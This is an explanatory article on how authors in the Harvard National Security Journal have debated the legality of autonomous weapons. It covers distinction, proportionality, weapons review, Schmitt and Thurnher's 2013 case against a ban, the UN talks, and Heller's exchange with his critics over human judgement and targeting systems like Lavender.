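# The Harvard National Security Journal on autonomous weapons and military AI law

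## The journal and the legal terms its authors use

The Harvard National Security Journal is a student-edited online law journal at Harvard Law School. It publishes work by law professors, military lawyers, government officials and other practitioners on subjects including surveillance courts, economic sanctions and the conduct of war. Since 2011, a small part of that work has dealt with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The journal's authors have debated whether such weapons can be lawful, whether a human must make the decision to kill, and who is accountable when a machine makes a mistake.

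### Founding and editions

Sources differ on whether the Harvard National Security Journal was founded in 2009 or 2010. An August 2009 post on its site announced that it had recently won approval as an official student journal and that its members now faced the harder job of launching an online publication. The journal is now called the Harvard Law School National Security Journal, and its current "About" page gives 2010 as the founding year, most likely because publication began then. As dean of the law school, Minow (2010) welcomed the journal in *Dialogue, Discourse, and Debate* on January 11 of that year, and the first volume's dated articles and essays followed between April and November.

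The founders wanted short pieces. Minow described a mixture of academic research, online encyclopedia and interactive blog. In an early call for papers, which survives as Inside Justice's *Call for Papers*, the journal sought articles of 3,000 to 5,000 words, along with news items and brief reviews of cases, books and legislation. The editors also kept the subject broad. In their preface to the first volume, Williams and Siders (2010) declined to define "national security" and listed robotic warfare and cybersecurity among its high-tech concerns.

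The articles soon grew much longer, and the journal came to have two editions. According to the Harvard National Security Journal's *Submissions* page of August 2022, the Main Edition published two issues a year, on the web and in the legal databases HeinOnline, Westlaw and LexisNexis. Its editors wanted articles of more than 11,000 words and preferred 15,000 or more. Scholars and practitioners could submit, but the editors did not accept articles written solely by a current law student. The Online Edition published pieces of up to 10,000 words, and its editors strongly encouraged submissions from students and recent graduates of any law school. Citations to web pieces from the early 2010s often carry a third label, "Features". One of these pieces, a February 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch by the law professor Michael Schmitt, is now listed under the journal's *Online Edition* (2022).

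The Online Edition has since closed and no longer takes submissions, according to the Harvard Law School National Security Journal's *Submissions* page, revised in September 2025. The journal now calls its Main Edition the "Print Journal", though its issues still appear online. Current students can now publish in it only as co-authors.

The journal's stated policy is to be non-partisan. It does not necessarily support the views in its articles, and it promises a balanced hearing to a wide range of views. It also encourages authors to respond to work it has published. On autonomous weapons, the direct replies all ran in the Online Edition. Replies there must now be close to full article length unless the editors make an exception.

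### Fourteen pieces in fifteen years

Few pieces in the Harvard National Security Journal concern autonomous weapons or AI. As it stood in March 2026, the journal's *Volume Archive* (2022) lists about 150 pieces across 17 volumes of the Main Edition. Judging by their titles, seven are on these subjects, a little under 5 per cent. Another seven are among the 100 Online Edition posts from April 2012 to June 2025, and three of those belong to a single symposium. The journal's AI tag page lists only two of the fourteen.

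- 2011: Vik Kanwar, *Post-Human Humanitarian Law*, a review essay in the Main Edition.
- February 2013: Michael N. Schmitt, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Online Edition, a reply to the Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity*.
- May 2013: Schmitt and Jeffrey S. Thurnher, *"Out of the Loop"*, Main Edition, a case against banning autonomous weapons.
- June 2013: Shane R. Reeves and Thurnher, *Are We Reaching a Tipping Point?*, Online Edition, on the balance between military necessity and humanity, with autonomous weapons as one of three examples.
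- June 2016: Daphné Richemond-Barak and Ayal Feinberg, *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, Main Edition, on "intelligent defense systems".
- 2017: Alan L. Schuller, *At the Crossroads of Control*, Main Edition, on AI in autonomous weapons.
- 2018: Rebecca Crootof, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, Main Edition.
- May 2020: Jonathan Fischbach, *A New AI Strategy to Combat Domestic Terrorism and Violent Extremism*, Online Edition.
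- January 2023: Fatemah Albader, *Exploring the Application of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, Online Edition, on when a state answers for an AI error.
- December 2023: Kevin Jon Heller, *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Main Edition.
- May 2025: Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Online Edition, a reply to Heller.
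- May 2025: Marta Bo, *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative*, Online Edition, also a reply to Heller.
- May 2025: Heller, *The Fetishization of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Online Edition, answering the replies.
- 2025: Jason Jia-Xi Wu, *Techno-Federalism*, Main Edition, on regulation and the AI race between the United States and China.

### What student selection means

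Students decide what the Harvard National Security Journal prints. A Submissions Editor accepts or rejects each manuscript, normally within six weeks, and a team of editors then edits the text with the author. The published policy mentions no outside referees. Membership is open to every student at the law school, so expertise on the board varies from year to year. One editor in chief, Daniel Freedline, for example, had researched lethal autonomous weapons at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology policy organisation, before starting law school.

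The Journal of National Security Law and Policy, founded in 2003, covers the same field but sends manuscripts to specialists for peer review. Its reviewers include law professors, academics from other disciplines, and members of the military, intelligence and civil liberties communities. They can prevent an article from being published if it gets the law or the technology wrong.

Students ordinarily select the articles in American law reviews, and this does not mark an article as weak. But acceptance does not show that experts in the law of war or machine learning have examined the claims. This probably matters most for technical predictions, because a student editor can check whether a footnote supports a sentence much more easily than judge whether sensors will one day distinguish a fighter from a farmer. Readers can test legal claims more easily because the treaties are public.

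Even peer review would not turn an article into law. States make the rules, through treaties and through practice they accept as legally binding. The Statute of the International Court of Justice treats the writings of leading scholars as a subsidiary means of determining what those rules are. The weight of an article in this journal therefore depends on its reasoning, its author's standing and its reception by other scholars. Published replies provide some of the scrutiny that referees would, but after publication. The first replies to Heller's article appeared in the journal 17 months after it did.

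### The rules on attack

The law of armed conflict, which many authors call international humanitarian law, is the body of international rules on how parties may fight a war. It binds both sides, whoever started the fighting. The fullest written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It still accepts the core principles below as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

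Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and on military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A soldier may fire at an enemy machine-gun crew but not at the baker across the street. If the baker picks up a rifle and joins the fighting, he becomes a lawful target for as long as he takes part. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

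Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a proper target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Destroying one parked army truck, for instance, would not justify bringing down the occupied apartment block beside it. The rule does not forbid all civilian deaths, and there is no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time, so a terrible result does not by itself prove a violation. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns who or what could make that judgement.

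Precautions in attack are the practical steps that go with these two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected or the expected harm excessive. "Feasible" means practicable under the conditions of the moment. If the civilian staff of an arms factory go home at six, and waiting would not disadvantage the attacker, the attacker should bomb the factory at night.

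Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This weapons review happens long before any battle. The United States reviews its own weapons under Defense Department rules. Before an army buys a new artillery shell, for example, its lawyers would look at test data on how far the shell lands from its aim point and what wounds its fragments cause. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the Protocol does not require it to publish the result, so outsiders can seldom check how thorough a review was.

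Reviewers have to distinguish weapons that are unlawful per se, meaning illegal in every use, from lawful weapons that are used unlawfully. A weapon is unlawful per se if no one can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires, if it by nature causes superfluous injury, or if a treaty bans it outright. A contagious disease is a clear example, because whoever releases it cannot confine it to soldiers. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots a prisoner with one uses it unlawfully.

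If autonomous weapons are unlawful per se, no state may use them anywhere. Otherwise, their legality depends on the particular system and on where and how it is used. In his February 2013 reply, Schmitt accused Human Rights Watch of blurring the distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful uses of weapons, according to the summary in the Harvard National Security Journal's online list.

### The American definition

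The law of armed conflict has no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. American authors usually start from the definition in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Defense Department issued in November 2012. It covers a weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". To "engage" here means to attack. The directive's glossary defines selecting a target as determining that a particular target or group of targets is to be engaged.

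This definition depends on who picks the target. A homing missile that chases an aircraft a pilot has chosen is only semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. A ship's gun that detects incoming missiles and fires on them unless a sailor intervenes is autonomous, because the directive expressly includes systems that a human supervises and can override. A weapon can be autonomous without learning or using anything an engineer would now call AI. The directive does not cover mines or cyber operations.

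The department reissued the directive in January 2023 with almost the same definition. It changed "human operator" to "operator", but the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the same weapons qualify. Both versions require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That is looser than meaningful human control, the contested standard that people must keep a real, informed say over each use of force. A commander might satisfy the American wording by switching a system on in a certain area for a certain time, without anyone approving each shot.

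The 2023 version made larger changes to procedure. It required AI-enabled weapons to be consistent with the AI ethical principles the department adopted in 2020, and set up a working group to support the officials who review new systems. As in 2012, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exemptions for some defensive systems. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this approval for urgent military need. The directive is internal department policy. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor changes the international rules on their use.

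## Schmitt and Thurnher's 2013 case against banning autonomous weapons

The journal's two main 2013 pieces on autonomous weapons responded to *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, which Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at the journal's own school, Harvard Law School, released on 19 November 2012. The report urged governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built one. Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the United States Naval War College, replied in February 2013. In May, he and a department colleague, Lieutenant Colonel Jeffrey Thurnher, expanded the reply into a 51-page article. Both men wrote in a personal capacity.

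### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch did not propose to ban semi-autonomous homing missiles, or ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Some experts expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years, according to the summary on Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity* page.

The legal argument in *Losing Humanity* began with distinction. Fighters in many current wars wear no uniform, and a civilian who has joined the fighting may be recognisable only by his actions. A soldier has to read that person's intentions, and the report argued that a machine would lack the human qualities to do so. An enemy could also fool its sensors by hiding weapons. Proportionality would be harder still for a machine, the report argued, because it takes more than "a balancing of quantitative data", and nobody could program the psychological processes behind a human judgement. The report also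 warned that a machine might go on attacking someone who was no longer fighting.

Other arguments would still apply even if sensors improved. Soldiers can feel compassion, and a dictator who orders troops to fire on their own people has to worry that they will refuse. Human Rights Watch (2012) also warned that obstacles to holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter violations. Finally, the report invoked the Martens Clause, a treaty provision from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers.

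A machine that could reliably identify fighters would have met only some of the report's objections. This is probably why the report called for a ban on the whole class of weapons rather than a performance standard.

### Why autonomy does not make a weapon unlawful per se

Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argued that if autonomous weapons could not meet the legal standards, customary law already prohibited them and a ban would not make them any more illegal. That is true, but it is a weak argument against a treaty, because states banned biological weapons by treaty even though customary law also prohibits them.

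To support the charge that Human Rights Watch had confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses, Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013) examined whether autonomy makes a weapon unlawful per se on any of the general grounds.

The first rule, against superfluous injury, concerns what a weapon does to the soldier it hits, so it makes no difference whether a person or a computer chose the target. An autonomous aircraft carrying bombs whose fragments surgeons cannot find would be unlawful because of the fragments, not because the aircraft is autonomous.

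A weapon is also unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a military objective. Schmitt and Thurnher compared autonomous weapons with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The Scud was too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city reliably, and firing it at cities was plainly unlawful. But Iraq could have used it lawfully against troops in open desert, so the missile itself was lawful. By the same reasoning, even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants could be used lawfully in some places, such as at sea far from shipping routes or against a tank formation in remote desert.

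The last test is whether the attacker can control the weapon's effects. Autonomous software that attacked a military network with code likely to spread into civilian systems might fail this test, but most autonomous weapons would not.

Whether an autonomous weapon is unlawful per se, however, depends on its intended use. An autonomous anti-personnel weapon designed for cities is unlawful per se if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. One designed for empty places does not need that ability, but there must be some way to confine it to those places and arguably to limit how long it operates.

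This leaves weapons review with a small role. Reviewers assess a weapon's intended use in the abstract and generally leave proportionality and precautions aside, because both depend on circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that reviews would impede autonomous weapons as a class. They gave the Martens Clause even less weight, since it applies only to matters that no treaty covers, and treaties now cover most matters. Nearly all the protection for civilians therefore has to come from the rules on how weapons are used.

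### The same weapon in a desert and in a town

To see how those rules would work, suppose a small unmanned aircraft searches an area its operator has marked on a map and attacks any large vehicle it finds. It cannot tell a tank from a bus.

Suppose an officer wants to send an autonomous weapon against an armoured column in an uninhabited desert. The rule of distinction doesn't prevent the attack, because there are no civilian vehicles, such as buses, to hit. The attack also satisfies proportionality, because the officer expects no civilian harm. The officer must still take precautions. If a surveillance aircraft could check the area first and measurably improve identification, the officer must use it, unless the risk to the aircraft or the need for it elsewhere makes this unreasonable. The officer must also keep the weapon inside the empty area and should limit how long it can search, because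 people may enter the area later.

If the enemy then moves its tanks into a town, sending the same weapon there would be an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. The weapon itself has not changed, and on Schmitt and Thurnher's account it is still not unlawful per se.

Suppose engineers then improve the weapon so that it recognises tanks reliably and can estimate how many people are nearby. The officer may be able to use it in the town, but has to compare it with the alternatives. If a remotely piloted aircraft would harm fewer civilians, with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator, the law forbids using the autonomous weapon. Schmitt called this duty to choose the least harmful means the key to the whole controversy, and complained that *Losing Humanity* had left out precautions in attack altogether.

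Their best argument against a total ban also rests on this duty. An autonomous weapon might one day have better sensors than any piloted aircraft, or carry non-lethal weapons that piloted aircraft lack. Banning it could leave civilians worse off, because a commander without it could lawfully use a more harmful piloted system, provided the expected harm was not excessive.

The argument works only if such weapons prove better at avoiding harm to civilians, which Schmitt admitted nobody could yet show. He and Thurnher also conceded that the duty is flexible, because it depends on what is feasible. An officer who fears that the enemy will jam the radio link to a remotely piloted aircraft could easily conclude that only the autonomous weapon is feasible.

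### Doubt and civilian harm as settings

The improved weapon in the town will often be unable to identify with certainty what it has found. Schmitt and Thurnher thought that doubt about a person's status prevents an attack only if it would make a reasonable human attacker with the same information hesitate.

Engineers would turn this into software by assigning values to what the sensors report. A small body, possibly a child's, would make it less likely that the target is lawful, while a rifle or a missile launch would make it more likely. The weapon would hold fire whenever doubt reached a set level. That level could be higher at a front line under attack than in a quiet district, and operators might lower it by radio after hearing that refugees had entered the area. An unmanned weapon could also wait to fire until someone shot at it, since it has no crew to protect.

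American forces already estimate civilian harm with a standard procedure that considers the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher had no doubt that a computer could make this estimate. But the estimate only determines how senior an officer must approve the attack. Someone still has to weigh the harm against the military advantage, which depends on the situation. For example, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far behind the lines.

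Schmitt and Thurnher proposed that a human decide in advance how much civilian harm each type of target would justify. They suggested that a limit of one civilian per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. With that limit, the weapon in the town would not attack a tank parked beside a bakery with five customers inside, but would attack one alone in a yard. Later software might raise the limit for a concentration of tanks, or for a tank driving towards the front.

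In his February article, Schmitt wrote that operators would have to be able to adjust these limits to the military situation. In their May article, he and Thurnher also accepted a fixed limit, if it was very conservative. A commander who thought that a tank no longer justified any civilian deaths would not use the weapon.

A limit on civilian deaths per target does not cap the total. If the limit is one civilian per tank, an attack on twenty tanks could kill twenty civilians, and whether that is excessive depends on what the whole operation achieves. A person would have to judge that before launch, without knowing how many tanks the weapon would find.

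### Human judgement and responsibility

Schmitt and Thurnher agreed with their critics that machines would not make subjective legal judgements in the foreseeable future, but disagreed about whether this matters. People make those judgements when they program the weapon and when they send it into battle, so in their view humans are never really "out of the loop". The numbers in the software are only "shut-down criteria" which determine when the weapon must stop or request guidance. They compared these criteria to rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may fire, which are often stricter than the law.

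The most important decision is whether to launch. The commander must understand the weapon's range and blast, and also the values someone has built into its software. A court would ask whether it was reasonable to use this weapon, with these settings, in this place. The decision becomes harder to defend the longer the weapon has been searching since its last update, because daily life in a town changes.

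Schmitt and Thurnher argue that people can still be held criminally responsible when a weapon is autonomous. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible, and so is an operator who sends one that cannot tell civilians from combatants into a crowded town. Commanders are responsible for crimes they ordered, or knew about and failed to stop or punish, and may also be responsible for crimes they should have known about. Designers are responsible only if they built the weapon for a criminal purpose.

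In each of these cases someone has done wrong. Schmitt and Thurnher did not analyze the case that worried Human Rights Watch most, in which everyone acts reasonably and the weapon still kills civilians. They acknowledged that autonomous weapons would malfunction, as weapons always have, but did not discuss this when they addressed accountability. Whether such a case leaves an accountability gap became a central issue in Kevin Jon Heller's later exchange with his critics.

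### Which parts are law and which are forecast

The distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful uses is settled law, as are the duties of attackers and the responsibility of commanders. Schmitt and Thurnher's reading of the rule on doubt is less secure. Additional Protocol I requires that a person be considered a civilian "in case of doubt", but doesn't specify how much doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher supported their narrower reading by citing the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of the law of cyber warfare of which Schmitt was general editor. They may well be right, since soldiers are rarely certain, but a stricter reading would require autonomous weapons to have much more cautious settings.

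Schmitt and Thurnher's technical claims are mostly forecasts. They expected future weapons to have general artificial intelligence and to learn from their surroundings. They dismissed the idea of weapons "taking on a life of their own" as a Hollywood invention, citing an interview with one official at a naval laboratory. They also quoted Noel Sharkey, an academic critic of autonomous weapons, who thought sensors of the time could "just about tell us that something resembles a human".

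Schmitt and Thurnher's legal conclusion can hold even if Sharkey is right. The law restricts these weapons to deserts and the sea if sensors stay poor, and allows them in more places if sensors improve. The legal scholar Markus Wagner, another critic they quoted, came quite close to this view. He thought that distinction and proportionality would limit autonomous weapons to "the rarest of circumstances", and concluded that the weapons would be useless.

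The argument also relies on a more important forecast, that commanders will understand the settings and keep a weapon fit only for the desert out of towns. Iraq's use of the Scud is a discouraging precedent, because the missile had lawful uses but Iraq repeatedly fired it at cities. Schmitt wrote that "the unlawful use of lawful weapons is far from rare" in armed conflicts. A supporter of a ban could accept everything he and Thurnher wrote about the law and still want to keep these weapons out of arsenals because of the risk of unlawful use.

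*Out of the Loop* predicted that armies will want autonomous weapons because combat will become too fast for human operators to keep up with, and quoted a retired colonel's warning of an environment "too complex for humans to direct". There is some tension between this and the paper's argument that also relied on a commander to foresee that environment well enough to choose the right settings. Such foresight is plausible in a slow search for tanks in a desert, but much less so in the fast, jammed battles that were supposed to make the weapons necessary.

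A weapon that learns may change its behaviour after launch and no longer match what the lawyers reviewed or what the commander was told. Schmitt and Thurnher held that any significant modification of a weapon calls for a new review, but they did not address whether learning counts as a modification. Alan Schuller's 2017 article in the journal was about control over weapons that use AI.

### Necessity, humanity and who decides

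A month after *Out of the Loop*, Thurnher published *Are We Reaching a Tipping Point?* with Shane Reeves, an army major who taught law at West Point. Reeves and Thurnher (2013) argued that the law of armed conflict rests on a balance between military necessity and humanity, and that campaigners were upsetting it. They objected to the proposed ban, to the claim that soldiers must try to capture enemies before killing them, and to the outcry over a rule in the *Tallinn Manual* under which civilian hackers who take part in a war may become targets.

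Schmitt and Thurnher feared that if the law became too demanding for armies, soldiers and states would dismiss it as impractical, and civilians would lose the protection it now gives. They thought campaign groups cared only about humanitarian aims and had little military expertise, so states should decide how to balance those aims against military needs.

The first point is reasonable, though they gave no evidence that a ban on weapons which did not yet exist would have this effect. The second depends mostly on who is calling for a ban. States would themselves decide on a treaty ban, so the argument is much weaker if many of them want one. Reeves and Thurnher also overstated the American safeguards. They wrote that the Defense Department's directive required human judgement over every decision to use lethal force, but it requires only "appropriate levels" of judgement.

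All three authors called a ban premature. That argument was bound to weaken with time, and it could support a pause as well as it supported rejecting a ban. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts. A moratorium would stop development while states learned more, without settling whether the weapons could ever be lawful.

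### The proposed ban in the UN talks

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, began in April 2013. That November, 117 states agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular arms. One protocol, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. It was the only modern example Schmitt and Thurnher could find of states banning a weapon before anyone fielded it, and they thought armies had given up very little by accepting it, because lasers that blind temporarily serve much the same purpose.

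According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal meetings followed from 2014 to 2016, and then an official group of government experts took over. In 2023 states told the group to draw up elements of a possible agreement by consensus, which in practice lets any one state block a decision.

Support for going further grew quickly near the end of that mandate. In 2025, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution that urged the group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). At the March 2026 session, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September.

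A review conference in Geneva had to make the decision that November. Talks ran past their deadline into Saturday 21 November, when the convention's 128 member states agreed to "launch the elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. The conference's president told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. The United States was also reluctant to bind itself.

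Schmitt and Thurnher thought a consensus to prohibit autonomous weapons was highly implausible, and so far they have been right. They also thought it improbable that any state would seriously consider a ban until the weapons were better understood. That prediction has been less accurate, since a majority of the states in Geneva favoured a legally binding agreement.

The plan has moved somewhat closer to Schmitt and Thurnher's view of the law. The president said the next stage should be to work out which weapons the law of armed conflict forbids and which ones states may keep but regulate. This is narrower than the 2012 demand to ban every fully autonomous weapon, and it does not settle how many weapons would be forbidden.

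Campaigners called the outcome "watered-down". They no longer describe the weapons as a future danger. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said autonomous weapons technology was already in use on the battlefield. As of December 2026, no treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class. States have until 2028 to produce a text, with no commitment that it will be binding.

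## Heller's defence of autonomous weapons and the 2025 replies

Schmitt and Thurnher had defended autonomous weapons by pointing to the people who program and launch them. Ten years later, Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argued that human judgement in battle is so poor that machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. Heller is a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen and advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes. He thinks a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat once the weapon can comply with the law of armed conflict at least as well as human soldiers, and must use it if it would also spare more civilians.

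### How much human judgement the law requires

Human Rights Watch had argued that a soldier must read people's intentions to tell fighters from civilians. Heller replied that the law mostly depends on what an attacker can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even when asleep. A soldier who wants to surrender is protected only if he shows it, for example by raising his hands or waving a white flag. A civilian who carries ammunition to the front line is taking a direct part in hostilities, whatever his motive. Heller treats these as recognition tasks that a machine could learn.

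Heller tests this on a hard case from *Losing Humanity*, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look like toys, a machine might recognise them faster than the soldier. If the mother shouts "put your toys down" in a foreign language, a machine could translate. But if the guns look real and she shouts nothing useful, Heller concedes that a person would be better at seeing that the children are playing. He then imagines a soldier who has not slept for 36 hours, has just seen a friend die, and meets fifteen-year-old boys. Heller thinks this soldier would very likely make a fatal mistake.

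Heller concedes more on proportionality. Like Schmitt and Thurnher, he thinks a machine would struggle to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. He doubts that soldiers do this much better, because there is no common unit for comparing a destroyed water supply with a destroyed tank. He also expects fewer hard cases with accurate weapons, since they endanger fewer bystanders. That is true only if the weapon has selected the right target. His example is a palm-sized drone that fires three grams of explosive into a person's forehead. It would spare bystanders, but it could still kill a civilian, such as a baker, whom it had misidentified.

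### The evidence on soldiers' errors

Most of Heller's case against human soldiers comes from psychology. In one experiment, Joshua Correll and colleagues briefly showed people pictures of Black and white men holding either a gun or an object such as a phone, and asked them to decide quickly whether to shoot. Participants shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They recognised the objects equally well in both cases, but needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. Heller describes the participants as police officers, but they were students and members of the public. The police officers Correll tested in a 2007 study did not have this lower threshold, which suggests that training helps more than Heller allows.

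In experiments closer to war, American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing the faces of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Naval air-defence officers worked through six 18-minute simulations and gave too much weight to evidence that fitted their conclusions, and experienced officers did no better than trainees.

Heller also cites studies of stress, fatigue and marksmanship:

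| Participants | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 US soldiers | Simulated combat, with reloading and a jammed weapon | 25% fell below the minimum standard of 23 hits in 40 |
| Norwegian military cadets | Extreme lack of sleep, then an order to shoot people they could not identify as combatants | 59% were willing to obey |
| Experienced infantry | High anxiety | Shooting accuracy fell by 20 to 40% |
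| Police officers | High anxiety, facing suspects who were armed or surrendering | Wrong decisions almost doubled, to nearly 20% |
| Soldiers | 49 minutes of demanding mental work before shooting | 16% more likely to shoot a target wrongly |

These results make it hard to use the calm, rational soldier as the standard that machines must meet. But they do not show that machines would do better, because none of the researchers tested a machine on the same task.

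Heller therefore rejected meaningful human control. He argued that a person supervising a weapon during a battle suffers from the same stress and tends to trust the machine too much. He preferred what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people would choose lawful targets beforehand and confirm that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. They would be rested and have time to think, but they would also have to foresee what the weapon will meet, the same difficulty that Schmitt and Thurnher's commander faced.

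### Dignity and the decision to kill

Some critics would reject autonomous weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. They argue that a machine violates its victim's dignity because it doesn't understand what a human life is and treats the person as a data point. Heller answered that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet doesn't see its victims as individuals either. Since the 1960s, navies have had a homing torpedo that attacks any submarine within range. He also denied that autonomous weapons "decide" to kill, since they carry out targeting rules that people wrote.

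Other critics say that victims suffer more when a machine kills them. Heller replied that someone hit by a missile cannot know what launched it, and might prefer an accurate machine to a soldier with a bayonet. But he admitted that no argument could refute the view that killing by machine is wrong whatever the consequences.

Schwarz and Renic (2025) defended that moral objection in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Neil Renic, who teaches ethics, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They argued that critics need not believe soldiers are good. In their view, even a soldier who fires blindly into an area understands what it means to kill and can take responsibility for it. They argued that a person who programs a weapon in advance makes a different decision, because the killing happens later and the programmer cannot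 know who will die. They also thought the torpedo was a poor comparison, since the newer weapons will choose among many more kinds of target with much more autonomy.

In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller asked why a killer's understanding of death should make war any less violent. He thought it wrong to refuse autonomous weapons if they would kill fewer civilians. This is a fair challenge to Schwarz and Renic's prediction that such weapons would make war more brutal, but it doesn't answer their moral objection, which never depended on the number of deaths.

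Heller suspected that they were really appealing to compassion, since only a human can choose not to kill. His 2023 article described British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War who saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man would reveal the position of their trenches. Heller thought such mercy could lead to more deaths later, and that soldiers carry out unlawful orders far more often than they refuse them. He argued that a machine could have a built-in rule against attacking anyone it identifies as a civilian. Such a rule might restrain a rogue officer, but it would not restrain the dictator who worried Human Rights Watch, because the dictator's own engineers would write it.

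### Faith in the technology

Schwarz and Renic also accused Heller of scrutinising humans while accepting manufacturers' claims. To show that machines can recognise uniforms, he had cited a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer products with 94.78 per cent accuracy. His evidence that machines can recognise guns with nearly 95 per cent certainty came from a promotional video for a product meant for shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is much evidence of how a system would perform on a battlefield with smoke, camouflage and an enemy trying to fool the sensors. Schwarz and Renic added that computer vision has particular trouble with human actions, which look different from each angle and in bad weather, and that developers have too few recordings of real violence to train on.

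Heller accepted the warning about companies and said that states must not leave weapons review to them. He did not defend the two figures. His forecast had also become more cautious. In the abstract of his 2023 article, Heller wrote that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers. In 2025 he expected this fairly soon in the air and at sea, but wrote that in dense cities it might take decades or never happen. Until then, a state that wants to use such a weapon has to prove it is good enough.

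Heller answered the objection about poor training data by saying that soldiers have the same problem. No exercise can make recruits truly fear death, so armies cannot know how they will behave when they feel that fear. A machine feels no fear, never sleeps, and can be trained in far more situations. This answer is good on fear but weaker on surprise, because a disguise that fools one weapon will probably fool every weapon with the same software, whereas soldiers differ from one another.

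Heller also claimed that his position, unlike his critics', could be proved wrong. But he predicted only that machines will "one day" do better, which is very hard to disprove because he gave no date.

### Gospel, Lavender and joint targeting

Marta Bo, who studies international criminal law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, objected in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) to comparing humans with machines at all. She pointed out that armies mostly use AI alongside people. British defence policy calls these human-machine teams its default approach. She thinks the important question is how people and AI work together and what errors they make jointly.

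Bo's main examples were Gospel and Lavender, two decision-support systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Such systems propose targets by combining intelligence like drone footage and intercepted communications. Bo relied on reports in +972 Magazine from November 2023 and April 2024, which said that Gospel proposes buildings and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. One of the magazine's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mostly to check that the target was male. Neither system is an autonomous weapon, because a person approves the attack, but Bo argued that this approval means little if the person has left the reasoning to the software.

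The Israeli military disputed this account in April 2024. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because the magazine's sources were anonymous and the military's procedures are secret. The problem extends beyond Israel. Schwarz and Renic cited a report that operators of Maven, an American targeting system, could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

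Heller agreed that Gospel and Lavender gave "significant cause for concern". He replied that some armies, including Ukraine's, will use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers directly, and that good software could help people choose targets more accurately. He argued that excessive trust in a machine does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that the danger when it is right is that people ignore it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* ignored data from their own combat system showing that an Iranian airliner was climbing, and shot it down, killing 290 people.

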